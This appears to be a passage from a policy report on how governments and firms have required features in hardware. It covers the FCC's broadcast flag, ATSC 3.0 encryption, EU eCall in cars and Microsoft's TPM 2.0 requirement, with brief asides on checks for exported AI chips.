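The Supreme Court had developed this test in three cases about cable television. It let the FCC regulate cable in 1968, narrowly upheld a further rule in 1972 and struck down another in 1979. The Court decided those cases mostly on the second condition, because cable systems plainly carry communications by wire, but the flag order failed the first condition.

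The FCC argued that it could regulate televisions at any time because the law defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" used to receive it. The court read the definition more narrowly. It covers only apparatus "incidental to" a transmission, so a receiver falls within the FCC's general authority only while it is receiving. The flag restricted the device only after the transmission was complete and did not affect whether a broadcast could be sent or received.

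The judges also reasoned that, under the FCC's reading, the agency could regulate anything that had once received a signal, so the first condition would exclude very little. They cited a 1972 case in which television viewers asked the FCC to halt construction of Chicago's Sears Tower because it would cause ghost images on their screens. In that case, another appeals court held that a skyscraper's effect on communications did not bring it under the FCC's control.

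Earlier legislation also suggested that the FCC lacked general power over receivers. Congress had passed one law in 1962 to let the FCC require all-channel tuners, and another in 1982 to let it require household electronics to resist radio interference. Neither would have been necessary if the FCC already had that general power. The FCC admitted that it had never used ancillary jurisdiction over equipment manufacturers in this way, but argued that no statute forbade it. The court rejected that argument because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

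Receiving a programme and handling it afterwards are harder to separate than the ruling suggests, because a computer can start passing on a broadcast while the station is still transmitting it. But the inference from the 1962 and 1982 Acts does not depend on that distinction, and it is hard to rebut. The FCC's earlier successes are also consistent with the inference. Congress had expressly authorised the tuner and V-chip mandates. The FCC did order mobile carriers to locate 911 calls before Congress legislated on the subject, but carriers, unlike television manufacturers, operate under FCC licences.

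### The failed bills and the rule's removal

After the ruling, NAB, the broadcasters' association, promised to ask Congress to give the FCC the authority it lacked, according to TV Tech's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*. In 2006 Senator Ted Stevens included that authority in a large telecommunications bill, which passed the Senate Commerce Committee but never reached a full Senate vote, mainly because of a dispute over net neutrality. A House bill for a similar flag in digital radio also failed. In August 2011 the FCC deleted the flag from its rulebook along with dozens of other obsolete media rules.

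The studios had persuaded three of the FCC's five commissioners to support the order in full, but they could not get a majority in both houses of Congress. Requiring express authority from Congress can therefore stop a mandate altogether, particularly one that benefits one industry at the expense of another.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

When the D.C. Circuit decided the flag case, courts normally followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The court did not defer to the FCC, because Congress had not delegated any authority over the subject. In 2013, the Supreme Court held in *City of Arlington v. FCC* that agencies could receive deference even on the extent of their jurisdiction. After that ruling, an agency with a plausible but doubtful claim to regulate a product had a fair chance of winning.

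*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that advantage. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers monitoring their catch. Chief Justice Roberts, who had upheld the digital tuner order as an appeals judge, wrote that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. A regulator that claims a new power over hardware under an old statute will rarely have done either.

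The flag order would have failed under either approach. *Loper Bright* matters more for closer cases, such as the FCC's extension of the CALEA wiretap law to broadband, which a court upheld in 2006 partly by deferring to the agency under *Chevron*. The FCC would now have to convince the judges that its reading was the best one, and so would the Commerce Department if it relied on its existing powers to require features in AI chips. Congress can still leave details to an agency. A statute that orders a particular feature and lets the agency write the technical rules is much safer from legal challenge than one that gives the agency a general mission. But a narrow statute soon becomes outdated, as the Audio Home Recording Act did.

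### The same control by private licence

Broadcasters have since found a way to control receivers without asking the FCC for a mandate. The current digital standard had to remain open so that sets already in people's homes would keep working. ATSC 3.0, the proposed replacement, started with almost no sets in use, and its designers provided for encryption. A set without the right keys can tune to an encrypted channel but cannot show it.

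The keys come through the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body founded by ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal, Univision and a group of large station owners called Pearl TV. Its system uses Widevine, Google's encryption for streaming video. In an October 2025 notice, the FCC described thousands of complaints from viewers, many of whom had bought receivers that stopped working on some channels when stations began encrypting them. The "NextGen TV" logo does not guarantee that a device can show encrypted channels, because a separate programme awards the logo.

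The best-known dispute involves SiliconDust, whose HDHomeRun box sends broadcasts from an aerial to screens around the home. It was the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box and the best-selling one on Amazon, but it has never obtained approval to decrypt. Pearl TV says that the box contains a chip from a Huawei subsidiary and lacks a necessary Widevine licence. SiliconDust replies that A3SA invented the requirements seven months after the company had certified several playback devices. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because A3SA's licensing terms are confidential, whereas the broadcast flag's approval process took place in public.

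A3SA says that it treats all makers of the same type of device equally and that encryption protects programmes from piracy. It also mentions "future monetization opportunities", which suggests that broadcasters want more than protection from copying. A3SA's rules currently let viewers make unlimited copies, keep them indefinitely and skip advertisements, but only for channels that a station also broadcasts in the old standard. These safeguards would lapse as the old broadcasts ended, when viewers would have no alternative. NAB has said it would not object to FCC rules on the subject.

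The licence may eventually bind stations as well. The ATSC 3.0 standard calls for each station to sign its signal digitally so that receivers can verify its source. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner, told the FCC that A3SA requires approved receivers to be able to reject signals that lack an A3SA certificate, which costs $998 a year. After a date that A3SA calls "high noon", these receivers could block an unsigned station or display a warning over it, even if the station does not encrypt its signal. A3SA could then take a federally licensed station off many screens by revoking its certificate.

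### What the FCC had done by late 2026

The limits on the FCC's authority may now protect A3SA. The D.C. Circuit, which would not let the agency restrict copying, might also stop it from guaranteeing that viewers can copy. In its notice, the FCC asked whether it could make A3SA's safeguards for copying permanent, and noted that the court had struck down similar rules for satellite television in 2013.

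The FCC has a better argument this time, because it would be regulating stations that hold its licences. The Communications Act defines broadcasting as transmission intended for the public. In 1987 the FCC included among the signs that a service is not broadcasting encryption that makes programmes unusable without a decoder, the need for special equipment from the provider, and a private contract with the viewer. It has asked whether encrypted ATSC 3.0 channels still count as broadcasting. They probably do if ordinary shops sell sets that can show them without a subscription, but the question gives the FCC some leverage over stations that it lacks over A3SA.

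Encryption also complicates the proposed ATSC 3.0 tuner mandate. Consumer groups argue that a set that cannot decrypt a channel does not "adequately" receive it under the 1962 Act. But if the FCC required sets to decrypt channels, every manufacturer would need A3SA's permission to comply with federal law. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes a tuner mandate, says that the cost of compliance and uncertainty about encryption already discourage manufacturers from including the tuners.

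In 2026 the argument spread to emergency alerts. Weigel claimed that the new system endangered them, but A3SA blamed the way two devices handled encryption, Winslow reported in June in *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (2026). SiliconDust then asked that stations lift encryption during a national alert test on 17 November. NAB objected that this would defeat the purpose of testing the system from start to finish (Kurz, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*, 2026). NAB was right that a test should reflect normal conditions, but under those conditions owners of uncertified receivers cannot see alerts on encrypted channels. SiliconDust said afterwards that three services had lifted their encryption and most had not (Radio & Television Business Report, *Silicondust*, 2026).

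The FCC had collected comments on encryption by February 2026 but had not adopted rules on it by early December. On 2 December its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 and was also considering 5G broadcasting, an auction of stations' spectrum, and doing nothing. He expected the question of broadcasters' spectrum to come before the FCC in 2027 (Tayloe and Daneman, *Carr*, 2026). Until the FCC acts, A3SA decides which receivers can show encrypted channels.

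## Emergency calling in European cars: from voluntary agreement to type approval

European governments can impose features on carmakers, much as A3SA can on television makers, because nobody can register a new car without official approval. Since 2018 that approval has required eCall, a system that phones the emergency number 112 after a crash and reports the car's position. Governments made eCall compulsory only after a voluntary agreement had put it in fewer than 1% of cars.

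### Why the voluntary agreement failed

The idea for eCall came from a German youth science competition in 2001, according to the European Emergency Number Association's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025). From 2004 the European Commission invited carmakers, mobile operators and governments to sign a memorandum of understanding. Signatories promised to support eCall but faced no penalty for delay.

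eCall works only if the car has the unit, the mobile network recognises the call, and the emergency centre can read the data. A carmaker that moved first would have charged its customers for a unit that few centres could understand. A government that moved first would have re-equipped its centres and then waited years for cars to call them. UHF television had been stuck in the same way.

The European Commission (2005) warned that eCall could be "substantially delayed" unless governments acted urgently. A year later, the European Commission (2006) put the plan back by a year because some governments had not committed themselves. Carmakers were now to offer eCall in new models from September 2010. Some of the delay was technical, since the full specification was not due until mid-2007, but governments were slow even to sign the agreement. Germany and Austria signed in June 2007, bringing the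 total to nine of the EU's 27 members (European Commission, 2007). The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, signed only in September 2009.

By June 2013, when the Commission proposed legislation, 0.7% of private cars in the EU had the technology, as Paun (2013), in *EC Proposes Mandated Emergency-Call Systems in New Cars by 2015*, reported. The unit would cost about €100 per car. In its proposal, the European Commission (2013) estimated the benefits of eCall per euro of cost up to 2033:

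| Policy | Benefit for each €1 of cost |
|---|---|
| No EU action | €0.29 |
| Voluntary approach | €0.68 |
| Mandate | €1.74 |

On these figures, eCall was worthwhile only if nearly every car had it. That is plausible, because an emergency centre needs much the same equipment for a thousand cars as for a million. The benefits were less certain. The Commission had claimed that eCall could save 2,500 lives a year, but according to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission's impact assessment gave a range of 1% to 10% for the fall in road deaths, depending on a country's population density, roads and emergency services.

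### How an eCall travels

Sensors such as those that fire the airbags detect a severe crash and trigger the eCall unit. The unit dials 112, and the network uses a marker in the call to route it to a centre equipped for eCall. Before anyone speaks, a modem in the car turns a short record into sounds and sends them down the voice line, and a modem at the centre turns them back into data. The operator can then talk to the people in the car. Occupants can also start the call by pressing a button.

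The record, called the minimum set of data, includes the time, the car's position and direction of travel, its identification number and its type of fuel. *eCall data analysis* (Maas, 2024), a study for the Dutch police and transport ministry, describes how the Dutch centre uses the identification number to look up the car's make and model in vehicle registers while the operator is talking.

An emergency call centre in Portugal has to be able to decode a call from a Czech car, so all carmakers must follow the same technical standards. But they can still interpret a standard differently. In 162 of the 2,150 Dutch calls that Maas analysed, the data sent by the car showed no occupants, probably because some carmakers counted only passengers and not the driver.

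### Two laws and the approval of a car

Legislators dealt with the mutual waiting by setting a deadline for each side. Decision 585/2014 required governments to equip their emergency centres for eCall by 1 October 2017 and at least six months before the vehicle rule took effect, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2013)315* (2014). The vehicle rule, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), requires eCall in new types of passenger car and light van from 31 March 2018. The Commission had wanted the requirement to start in October 2015, but Parliament and the member states took almost two years to agree.

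The Regulation relies on type approval, the same kind of design certification that Europe uses for tachographs. For a car, the process has four stages:

1. The maker applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority.
2. A technical service, which is a testing organisation that the authority has designated, carries out or supervises the tests. For eCall these include a full-scale crash, after which the unit must still place a call and the microphone and loudspeaker must still work.
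3. The authority issues a certificate for the type, which every other member state must accept.
4. The maker supplies each car with a certificate of conformity, a declaration that the car matches the approved type.

Approval covers the whole vehicle, including its brakes, lights and emissions. In 2015 legislators added eCall to the list of requirements as item 72, so a maker whose eCall unit failed could not get the car approved. Registration offices ask for the certificate of conformity, which is the maker's own declaration, before they register a new car. That declaration rests on an outside test of the design, and the approval authority can check that the factory is still building the approved design.

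Importers face the same rule because registration does not depend on where a car was built. A manufacturer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so that the authorities can hold somebody responsible. The EU regulation requires national penalties to cover false declarations, falsified test results and withheld data.

The Regulation exempts models made in small series and vehicles approved one at a time. EU law does not require these vehicles to meet the usual rules on protecting occupants in frontal and side impacts, so they may lack suitable crash sensors. The 2018 date left a larger gap because it applied only to new types, and a maker could keep selling an older design without eCall. Carmakers replace their designs often enough that most of this gap has closed. In *Spoiler Alert*, a review for the RAC Foundation (a British motoring research charity), Reed (2025) found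 eCall in over 99.5% of new cars sold in the UK, which kept the rule after leaving the EU.

Some carmakers already sold their own emergency services, in which the car calls a private operator who passes real emergencies on to the public centre. The Regulation let them continue, provided that the car also has the public system, the public system takes over if the private one fails, and the owner can choose the public one at any time.

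### Parallel rules in Russia and at the United Nations

Russia built a similar system, ERA-GLONASS, named after the country's navigation satellites. The government required the unit in new types of car from 2015 and in all new cars from 2017, ahead of the EU. In 2022, sanctions cut off the supply of parts, and the government, which controls car registration, temporarily let carmakers leave out the unit, along with airbags and anti-lock brakes.

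UN Regulation 144, in force since July 2018, sets common tests for emergency call units and the vehicles fitted with them. The tests cover data transmission, positioning, power supply, sound quality and resistance to impact. The test laboratory cetecom advanced describes the regulation as valid in 56 countries, including Russia, Japan and South Korea. Those countries can therefore recognise one another's approvals, but each decides whether its cars must have the unit.

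### Privacy limits inside the mandate

A satellite receiver and a mobile connection in every car could also have been used to follow every driver. Legislators answered this objection in the Regulation itself, which limits both what the unit can do and what others may do with its data:

- The unit must not be traceable or subject to constant tracking.
- It must continuously delete its stored data, and may keep only the car's last three locations.
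- Nobody outside the unit may have access to those locations before an eCall begins.
- Emergency centres may use the data only to handle the emergency, and must then delete them.

The first three limits are design requirements, so they can be tested during approval, and a maker that breaches them faces penalties. They also fit eCall's purpose, because the unit does not need to contact a network until something goes wrong. Location checks on exported AI chips could not adopt the same limit on network contact, because they are meant to confirm where a chip is when nobody has reported a problem.

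EENA considers the privacy concerns resolved. That is fair for the required 112 system, but many cars also have internet services from the manufacturer, which may transmit the car's location with the owner's consent. The Regulation bars these services from exchanging personal data with the eCall unit but does little else to restrict them, so the car may still be tracked through them.

### Coverage, false alarms and lives saved

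eCall has spread slowly through the fleet because cars last a long time. Baldini, Brahmi and Carabin (2026) modelled this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Belkow (2026) reports their results in *Analys av EU:s rapport om äldre eCall i fordon*, written for the Swedish Transport Agency. They estimate that cars with the original kind of eCall will peak at just over 25% of the EU fleet in 2026, eight years after the mandate began, and that cars with a newer kind will make up nearly another 25% by the end of 2033. Fewer than half of cars would then have either kind, whereas the Commission expected full coverage by that year in its 2013 proposal. The mandate began later than the Commission had planned, but this explains only part of the shortfall.

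EENA reports that emergency centres in Europe received 421,000 eCalls in 2021 and 658,000 in 2023. Most eCalls are false alarms. In 15 countries that gave figures for 2024, 15% of eCalls (53,682 of 356,746) were real emergencies. The rates vary so much that countries may be counting differently. Malta classed all 18 of its eCalls as real, while Portugal classed 98.3% of its 15,626 as false.

Most false alarms come from the manual call button. In the Netherlands in December 2023, operators passed on 207 of 266 automatic calls to a regional emergency centre, or 78%, but only 252 of 1,884 manual ones, or 13%. Reed blames misuse of the button, poor design, faults and demonstrations at car dealerships. But the button also accounted for more than half of the Dutch calls that operators passed on, perhaps because people use it for illness or to report somebody else's accident. Removing the button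 would have sharply reduced false alarms but also lost many useful calls.

Faulty units made a further 686 calls, nearly a quarter of the month's total, which Maas had to discard because they contained unusable data. All of them came from three SIM cards. A person who keeps ringing 112 for no reason will eventually stop, but a broken unit may not. Maas warns that one such unit could make a centre unreachable for other eCalls.

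False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a fast call. If they lead operators to wait for a second report before sending an ambulance, eCall does not help the person who needs it most, an unconscious driver on an empty road. Operators cannot always call the car back, because some mobile networks block the international numbers that many eCall units use.

The Commission predicted in 2009 that eCall could halve response times. EENA says eCall has cut them, particularly on rural roads, but gives no measurements. Trafikanalys (2024), a Swedish government agency, looked for a systematic evaluation of eCall's effects since 2018 and found none.

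Finland has since produced one. Researchers combined emergency calls, rescue records and crash investigations, and estimated that eCall had prevented about one road death between 2019 and 2023, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. They could not identify the crash in question. Finland has about 200 road deaths a year, or 1,000 over the period, and about one in eight of its cars and vans now has eCall. If every vehicle had it, the same effect would be roughly

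(1 / 1,000) × 8 = 0.8% of road deaths

and probably somewhat more, because fewer than one in eight vehicles had eCall at the time. This would put eCall near the bottom of the official range of 1% to 10%. An estimate based on a single death can't support much more than that, but it gives no encouragement to anyone hoping for 10%.

### When the networks close

The technical standards listed in the Regulation worked only on 2G and 3G, according to an article published by Mondaq, although the Regulation itself did not specify a generation of mobile network. 2G and 3G networks hold a line open for each call, so the modem's sounds arrive intact. The newer 4G and 5G networks break speech into packets of data and need a different kind of eCall. A carmaker could not switch to 4G on its own, because emergency centres would not have been able to process the call. American phone companies had more freedom,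 since they could change how they located 911 callers without asking the FCC.

Operators were already planning to close their old networks. The GSMA (2019) listed companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway that intended to shut down 2G by the end of 2020. The EU adopted rules for 4G and 5G only in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024). For the six years before that, the law required carmakers to install equipment that the networks would stop supporting within the life of the car.

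| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Emergency centres can receive 2G/3G eCalls |
| March 2018 | New types of car have 2G/3G eCall |
| January 2026 | New types have 4G/5G eCall, and existing centres can receive it |
| January 2027 | New cars of any type approved since March 2018 have 4G/5G eCall |

The 2027 rule is much stricter than the 2018 one because it applies to designs already in production. From 1 January 2027, national authorities must treat non-compliant new cars' certificates of conformity as invalid, so nobody will be able to register those cars. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.7.2025* (2025) softened this slightly, because a maker that changes only the communication part of an approved unit may not have to crash-test another car to prove that the unit works.

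None of this helps the cars already on the road. Baldini and colleagues estimate that 66.8 million passenger cars will have 2G/3G eCall at the end of 2027. About 28.8% of them may also have a private emergency service that works on 4G, and software could upgrade roughly 1.2 million more. That leaves

66.8 million × (1 − 0.288) − 1.2 million ≈ 46 million cars

that would need a new device. The private services are an imperfect substitute, because some countries' centres do not accept their calls and owners may have to keep up a subscription, whereas the law promised everyone a free public service.

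Owners cannot yet buy an add-on device to fix the problem. A second study for the Commission, which the Commission summarised in *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026), predicts that none will be available before 2030. It recommends that each country keep at least one 2G or 3G network running until then. European telecoms regulators have also said that some operators may have to support the old networks for longer than they planned, according to a June letter from EENA (2026). Sweden nevertheless expects to have closed its 2G and 3G networks by the end of 2027.

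Nobody wants to pay to keep eCall working in older cars. Keeping an old network running costs operators money and ties up radio spectrum that they could use for newer services. *5G Automotive Association's Position Paper on the eCall Legacy Fleet* (2024), from a group of car and telecoms companies, argues that industry cannot be liable for "obsolete legislative requirements" and calls both retrofitting cars and keeping old networks running longer implausible. Carmakers did install what the law required. But some cars can be upgraded through software, which shows that their makers chose hardware with 4G in mind and that others could have done the same.

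Meanwhile, some new cars have emergency calling systems that the emergency services are not yet ready for. British government guidance, *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026), says that most new cars are getting 4G/5G eCall but that it may not work before 31 March 2027. It tells drivers to use a mobile phone or a roadside telephone in an emergency until then.

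## The TPM 2.0 requirement for Windows 11

Microsoft made PC makers install the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor now in nearly every new Windows computer, without the kind of law Europe needed to get eCall into cars. In 2016 it began requiring TPM 2.0, the current version, for new PC models to be certified for Windows, and in 2021 it required the same version for running Windows 11. Manufacturers had been shipping earlier TPMs since 2003, but few owners had used them.

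### One boot and one remote check

A TPM stores cryptographic keys where the computer's main software cannot read them, and it can use those keys to sign data when Windows requests it. Malware that takes over Windows may be able to request signatures too, but it cannot copy the keys and use them on another machine.

The TPM also keeps a record of the software that started the computer. Segall, in *TPM 101*, explains that it has no view of anything outside itself, so other software has to send it the information. When the computer is switched on, a small, fixed part of the firmware runs first. It measures the rest of the firmware by calculating a hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. Each stage then measures the next before starting it, and the TPM combines each measurement with the value already in a register:

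new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software can add to the register but cannot overwrite it. Suppose the numbers had only two digits and, instead of a real hash, the TPM multiplied the old value by 7, added the measurement and kept the last two digits. If somebody has altered the loader, the program that starts Windows, its measurement might change from 58 to 59:

| Stage | Measurement | Register after a normal boot | Register with an altered loader |
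|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | None | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Loader | 58 or 59 | 75 | 76 |
| Windows | 12 | 37 | 44 |

The firmware measured the altered loader before running it, so the loader cannot conceal the change. With this toy rule, an attacker could add one more measurement that brought the register back to 37. But a real hash has up to 78 digits, and no computer could find a measurement that produces the right one.

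BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can have the TPM release its key only if the register holds the expected value. A thief who starts a stolen laptop with different software then does not get the key.

The same record lets another computer check this one, for example when an employee's laptop connects to the payroll system:

1. The payroll server sends the laptop a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs that number together with the register values.
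3. The server checks the signature, and checks certificates showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM.
4. The server compares the values with those it expects, and admits or refuses the laptop.

The random number stops the laptop from sending a report made before an infection. According to Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview*, an organisation can use such a check to find out whether a device has BitLocker turned on. The check only identifies the software, so a laptop running a genuine but badly flawed version of Windows would pass. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses attestation to check AI chips in data centres.

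### Early fears about control

Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance in 1999 to develop the technology behind the TPM, and a successor, the Trusted Computing Group, took over in 2003. Intel had planned to put similar functions in its own processors, but the public reacted badly to a first step, the serial number in the Pentium III. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, suggests that this is why Intel wanted other companies involved.

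Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that the design would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He said its original purpose was to stop people copying films and music, but software companies could also use it to keep their customers. For example, a law firm can normally change word processors by installing a new one and converting its files. But if a thousand clients had sent it documents locked to Microsoft's software, it would need permission from each client to convert them. Critics called the device the "Fritz chip" after Senator Fritz Hollings, whose bill to require such technology in all consumer electronics failed.

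In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen (2003) accepted that the hardware could improve security and objected mainly to letting outsiders check remotely what software a computer was running. Some banks' websites claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could make another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. A signed report from a TPM would prevent this, so any company with enough market power could dictate what software its customers ran. Schoen wanted the owner's wishes to prevail over those of outsiders. That would work well for people protecting their own PCs, but it would defeat a check on an exported AI chip, because the regulator distrusts the chip's owner.

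These fears were reasonable, since nothing in the hardware prevented such uses, but most of them did not come true on PCs. Film studios relied on HDCP and other systems instead, and law firms can still change word processors. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner who had called the technology "treacherous computing", said in 2015 that the TPMs then in PCs were not dangerous, because the industry had failed to use them for copy protection. He later decided that TPM 2.0 was a threat after all. The TPM's obscurity also helped prevent these uses, because a website could not demand a signed report when most of its visitors had their TPMs switched off.

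### Hundreds of millions of idle chips

In the mid-2000s the research firm IDC forecast that TPM shipments would grow from around 20 million in 2005 to over 250 million by 2010, according to eWeek, but use of the chips did not keep up. Wilson (2011), in *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*, describes a trusted computing conference where a speaker asked people to stand if they thought the technology was ready to deploy, and nobody stood, even though the room was full of its supporters. Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'* cites estimates that owners left 99% of TPMs off.

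The Trusted Computing Group had recommended that owners have to turn the TPM on themselves, which partly met the objection about control. The group's paper *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules* concluded that this policy had "inadvertently hindered" the use of more than 400 million TPMs. Some manufacturers shipped TPMs turned on and others shipped them turned off, and settings could differ between one company's product lines, so developers could not count on a working TPM and had little reason to write software that used one. Turning on an older TPM also generally required someone to be physically present at the machine, according to Microsoft's *TPM Fundamentals*. That is a lot of work for a company with 10,000 PCs.

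Government buyers helped put TPMs in office computers. In 2007, the US Defense Department began requiring them in new computers where available. *History of the TPM* (Arthur, Challener and Goldman, 2015) mentions that a council of presidential advisers recommended wider government use. But purchasing rules had less influence on home computers. In 2016, TPMs were common in business PCs but much less common in consumer models, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*.

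### The conditions of 2016 and 2021

Microsoft had planned to require TPM 2.0 for certification from January 2015, but made it optional shortly before that date. The requirement took effect on 28 July 2016. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* states that all new models for desktop Windows, and existing models with a major hardware change, must include TPM 2.0 and have it switched on. Requiring it to be switched on dealt with the problem of idle chips. Like the first eCall deadline, the rule applied to new designs, so makers could keep selling older ones.

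Unlike Windows 10, Windows 11, which Microsoft announced in June 2021, requires a PC to have a TPM. Microsoft's documentation at first gave the older TPM 1.2 as the minimum, but the company then corrected this to 2.0, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses TPM Chip Requirements For Windows 11*. Microsoft also published a list of acceptable processors. Intel's had to be from the eighth generation or later, and the eighth generation had been on sale for only about four years.

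The processor list excluded some PCs that met the 2016 condition. A computer sold in early 2017 could have TPM 2.0 switched on and still be ineligible because of its seventh-generation Intel processor. After protests, Microsoft tested more of these computers and accepted a few models. It kept the other requirements, including the TPM.

### Why PC makers went along

PC makers needed Windows. Fortune (2015) reported that nine in ten desktop computers ran it in June 2015. A manufacturer that refused to include a TPM could still have sold PCs with Linux, but to a much smaller market. All manufacturers faced the same condition, so none could undercut the others by leaving the TPM out of its Windows PCs.

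The requirement was also cheap to meet. The industry had already agreed on a standard, and several companies made the chips. Intel and AMD had begun supplying the function in firmware that ran on their processors, as TechSpot reports, so PC makers did not need to buy or install an extra part. Microsoft accepted a separate chip, a circuit inside another chip, or firmware. Performance standards typically allow this freedom, although the TPM specification prescribes in detail what each version must do.

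Using several designs limited the damage when one failed. In 2017 researchers found that a code library in many TPMs from Infineon, a German chipmaker, produced weak keys. Infineon had to issue new firmware, but other makers' TPMs did not have the fault. Each TPM also has its own secret key, so extracting one does not compromise the rest, whereas the disclosure of HDCP's single master key affected every device. In 2022 AMD acknowledged that its firmware TPM could interfere with a PC's performance, and supplied a fix.

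The long wait made the 2021 decision easier. Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says that most PCs sold in the previous five years could run TPM 2.0, so many owners needed only to change a setting. This supports CNAS's proposal to install features in AI chips before anyone needs them. But the TPM had no mandatory use for most of that time, and buyers might have objected more if they had known Windows would later require it.

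### What happened to older PCs

The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that the end of Windows 10 support could make 240 million PCs hard to resell and send them to landfill. PIRG, an American consumer group, estimated that up to 400 million could not run Windows 11. Both figures reflect all of Microsoft's requirements, and nobody has published a reliable count of PCs that failed only because of the TPM.

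Some owners of ineligible PCs got around the installation check and installed Windows 11 anyway. Microsoft can refuse to support these PCs, but it cannot inspect everyone's computer. According to Petri's *No U-Turn on Windows 11 TPM Requirement*, those PCs display a warning and may not receive updates. The possible loss of updates is an effective threat against businesses, which need security fixes, but a weaker one against hobbyists.

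Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. The PCs kept working, but without new security fixes they became riskier to use. Microsoft initially offered consumers another year of fixes, for $30 or free on certain conditions, such as backing up their settings to Microsoft's servers. Businesses could buy up to three years at a price that started at $61 per PC and doubled each year:

$61 + $122 + $244 = $427

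Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributes recent moves to Windows 11 mainly to this rising cost.

StatCounter, a company that measures visits to websites, publishes the usual estimates of how many Windows PCs run Windows 11. The figures below come from reports by Novyny.LIVE (*Windows 10 is falling behind*), Windows Central (*Windows 11 market share jumped double-digits two months in a row*, 2026) and IT之家 (*2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额*, 2026):

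| Month | Windows 11's share of Windows PCs |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 55% |
| December 2025 | 50.7% |
| January 2026 | 62.4% |
| February 2026 | 72.8% |
| June 2026 | 69.9% |
| July 2026 | 68.9% |

StatCounter's methods probably explain much of the monthly change, because it is hard to believe that more than a fifth of the world's Windows users switched in two months and that some of them then switched back. But a share of roughly 70% fits other evidence. *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam* (Hales, 2026) reports a similar figure from a June survey by a games shop, and in October Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) put the overall share above 70%, five years after the release. The share of PCs with TPM 2.0 must be higher, because many Windows 10 users have eligible PCs but have chosen not to upgrade.

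### China, special editions and other operating systems

China restricts the use of foreign TPMs and has a rival standard built around Chinese encryption. Lenovo has sold PCs there with a Chinese chip called Hengzhi, which does not follow the Trusted Computing Group's specifications and caused trouble for people installing Windows 11. Microsoft had already made a Windows 10 edition that lets the Chinese government use its own encryption algorithms. Digital Trends reports that manufacturers can leave the TPM out of some special-purpose systems, but apparently only with Microsoft's approval. A government that controls a large market could therefore negotiate an exception that is unavailable to the owner of a five-year-old laptop.

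The standard also allows for national differences. TPM 1.2 supported only a few algorithms, but TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers add others, which Microsoft expected to reduce the need for exceptions for particular countries. A Chinese company, Nationz, is among the registered makers of TPMs.

Microsoft exempted some of its own products. The TPM was optional in a version of Windows for small connected devices and, at first, in most servers. Microsoft later announced that servers would also need a TPM to be certified.

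Apple did not need Microsoft's certification. It put TPMs in some Macs in 2006, soon dropped them, and from 2016 built its own security processor, which is incompatible with the TPM standard. Linux can use a TPM but does not require one. People who buy an ordinary PC for Linux still usually get a TPM, because few manufacturers would design a separate model without one, so Microsoft's condition reached many computers that never run Windows.

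### Whether the security was worth the cost

A TPM makes data on a stolen laptop much harder to read, helps reveal software that has tampered with the boot, and keeps sign-in keys away from ordinary malware. Practical 365's *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context* points out that it does not stop ransomware from encrypting files or help someone who gives a password to a fraudulent website. Ransomware and phishing are among the attacks people are most likely to face.

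Microsoft's figures make a weaker case than they first appear to. In Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021), it reported that PCs below its requirements had 52% more serious crashes, while those that met them were 99.8% crash-free. If both figures measure the same thing, the crash rate rises from 0.2% to

0.2% × 1.52 ≈ 0.3%

which few owners would notice. The comparison also covers all the requirements together, and older PCs may crash more because of their drivers. Microsoft also cited 67% fewer compromises at organisations that had adopted stronger sign-in methods. That supports better sign-in, which a TPM can assist, but organisations can also use other devices for it.

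The main complaint is that people had to replace computers that still did everything they wanted. Microsoft was a poor judge of whether the requirement was justified, because it sells a Windows licence with most new PCs. Like the HDCP licensor, it did not have to justify its rules in public as a regulator would.

Microsoft's best argument for the requirement is that an optional TPM had already failed. Developers had ignored it for a decade because they could not assume that users had one, and letting Windows 11 run without it would have prolonged the problem. This justifies the 2016 condition, which cost buyers very little. The argument is less convincing for PCs already in use, because most of them would have worn out within a few more years. Microsoft could have let them run Windows 11 with fewer protections until then, though it would have had to support both kinds of PC.

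Some TPMs are still turned off. Microsoft (2026) said that in September it would add a check to its security software for businesses to find eligible Windows devices without TPM 2.0 enabled.

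## Market-access rules for connected equipment, 2018 to 2026

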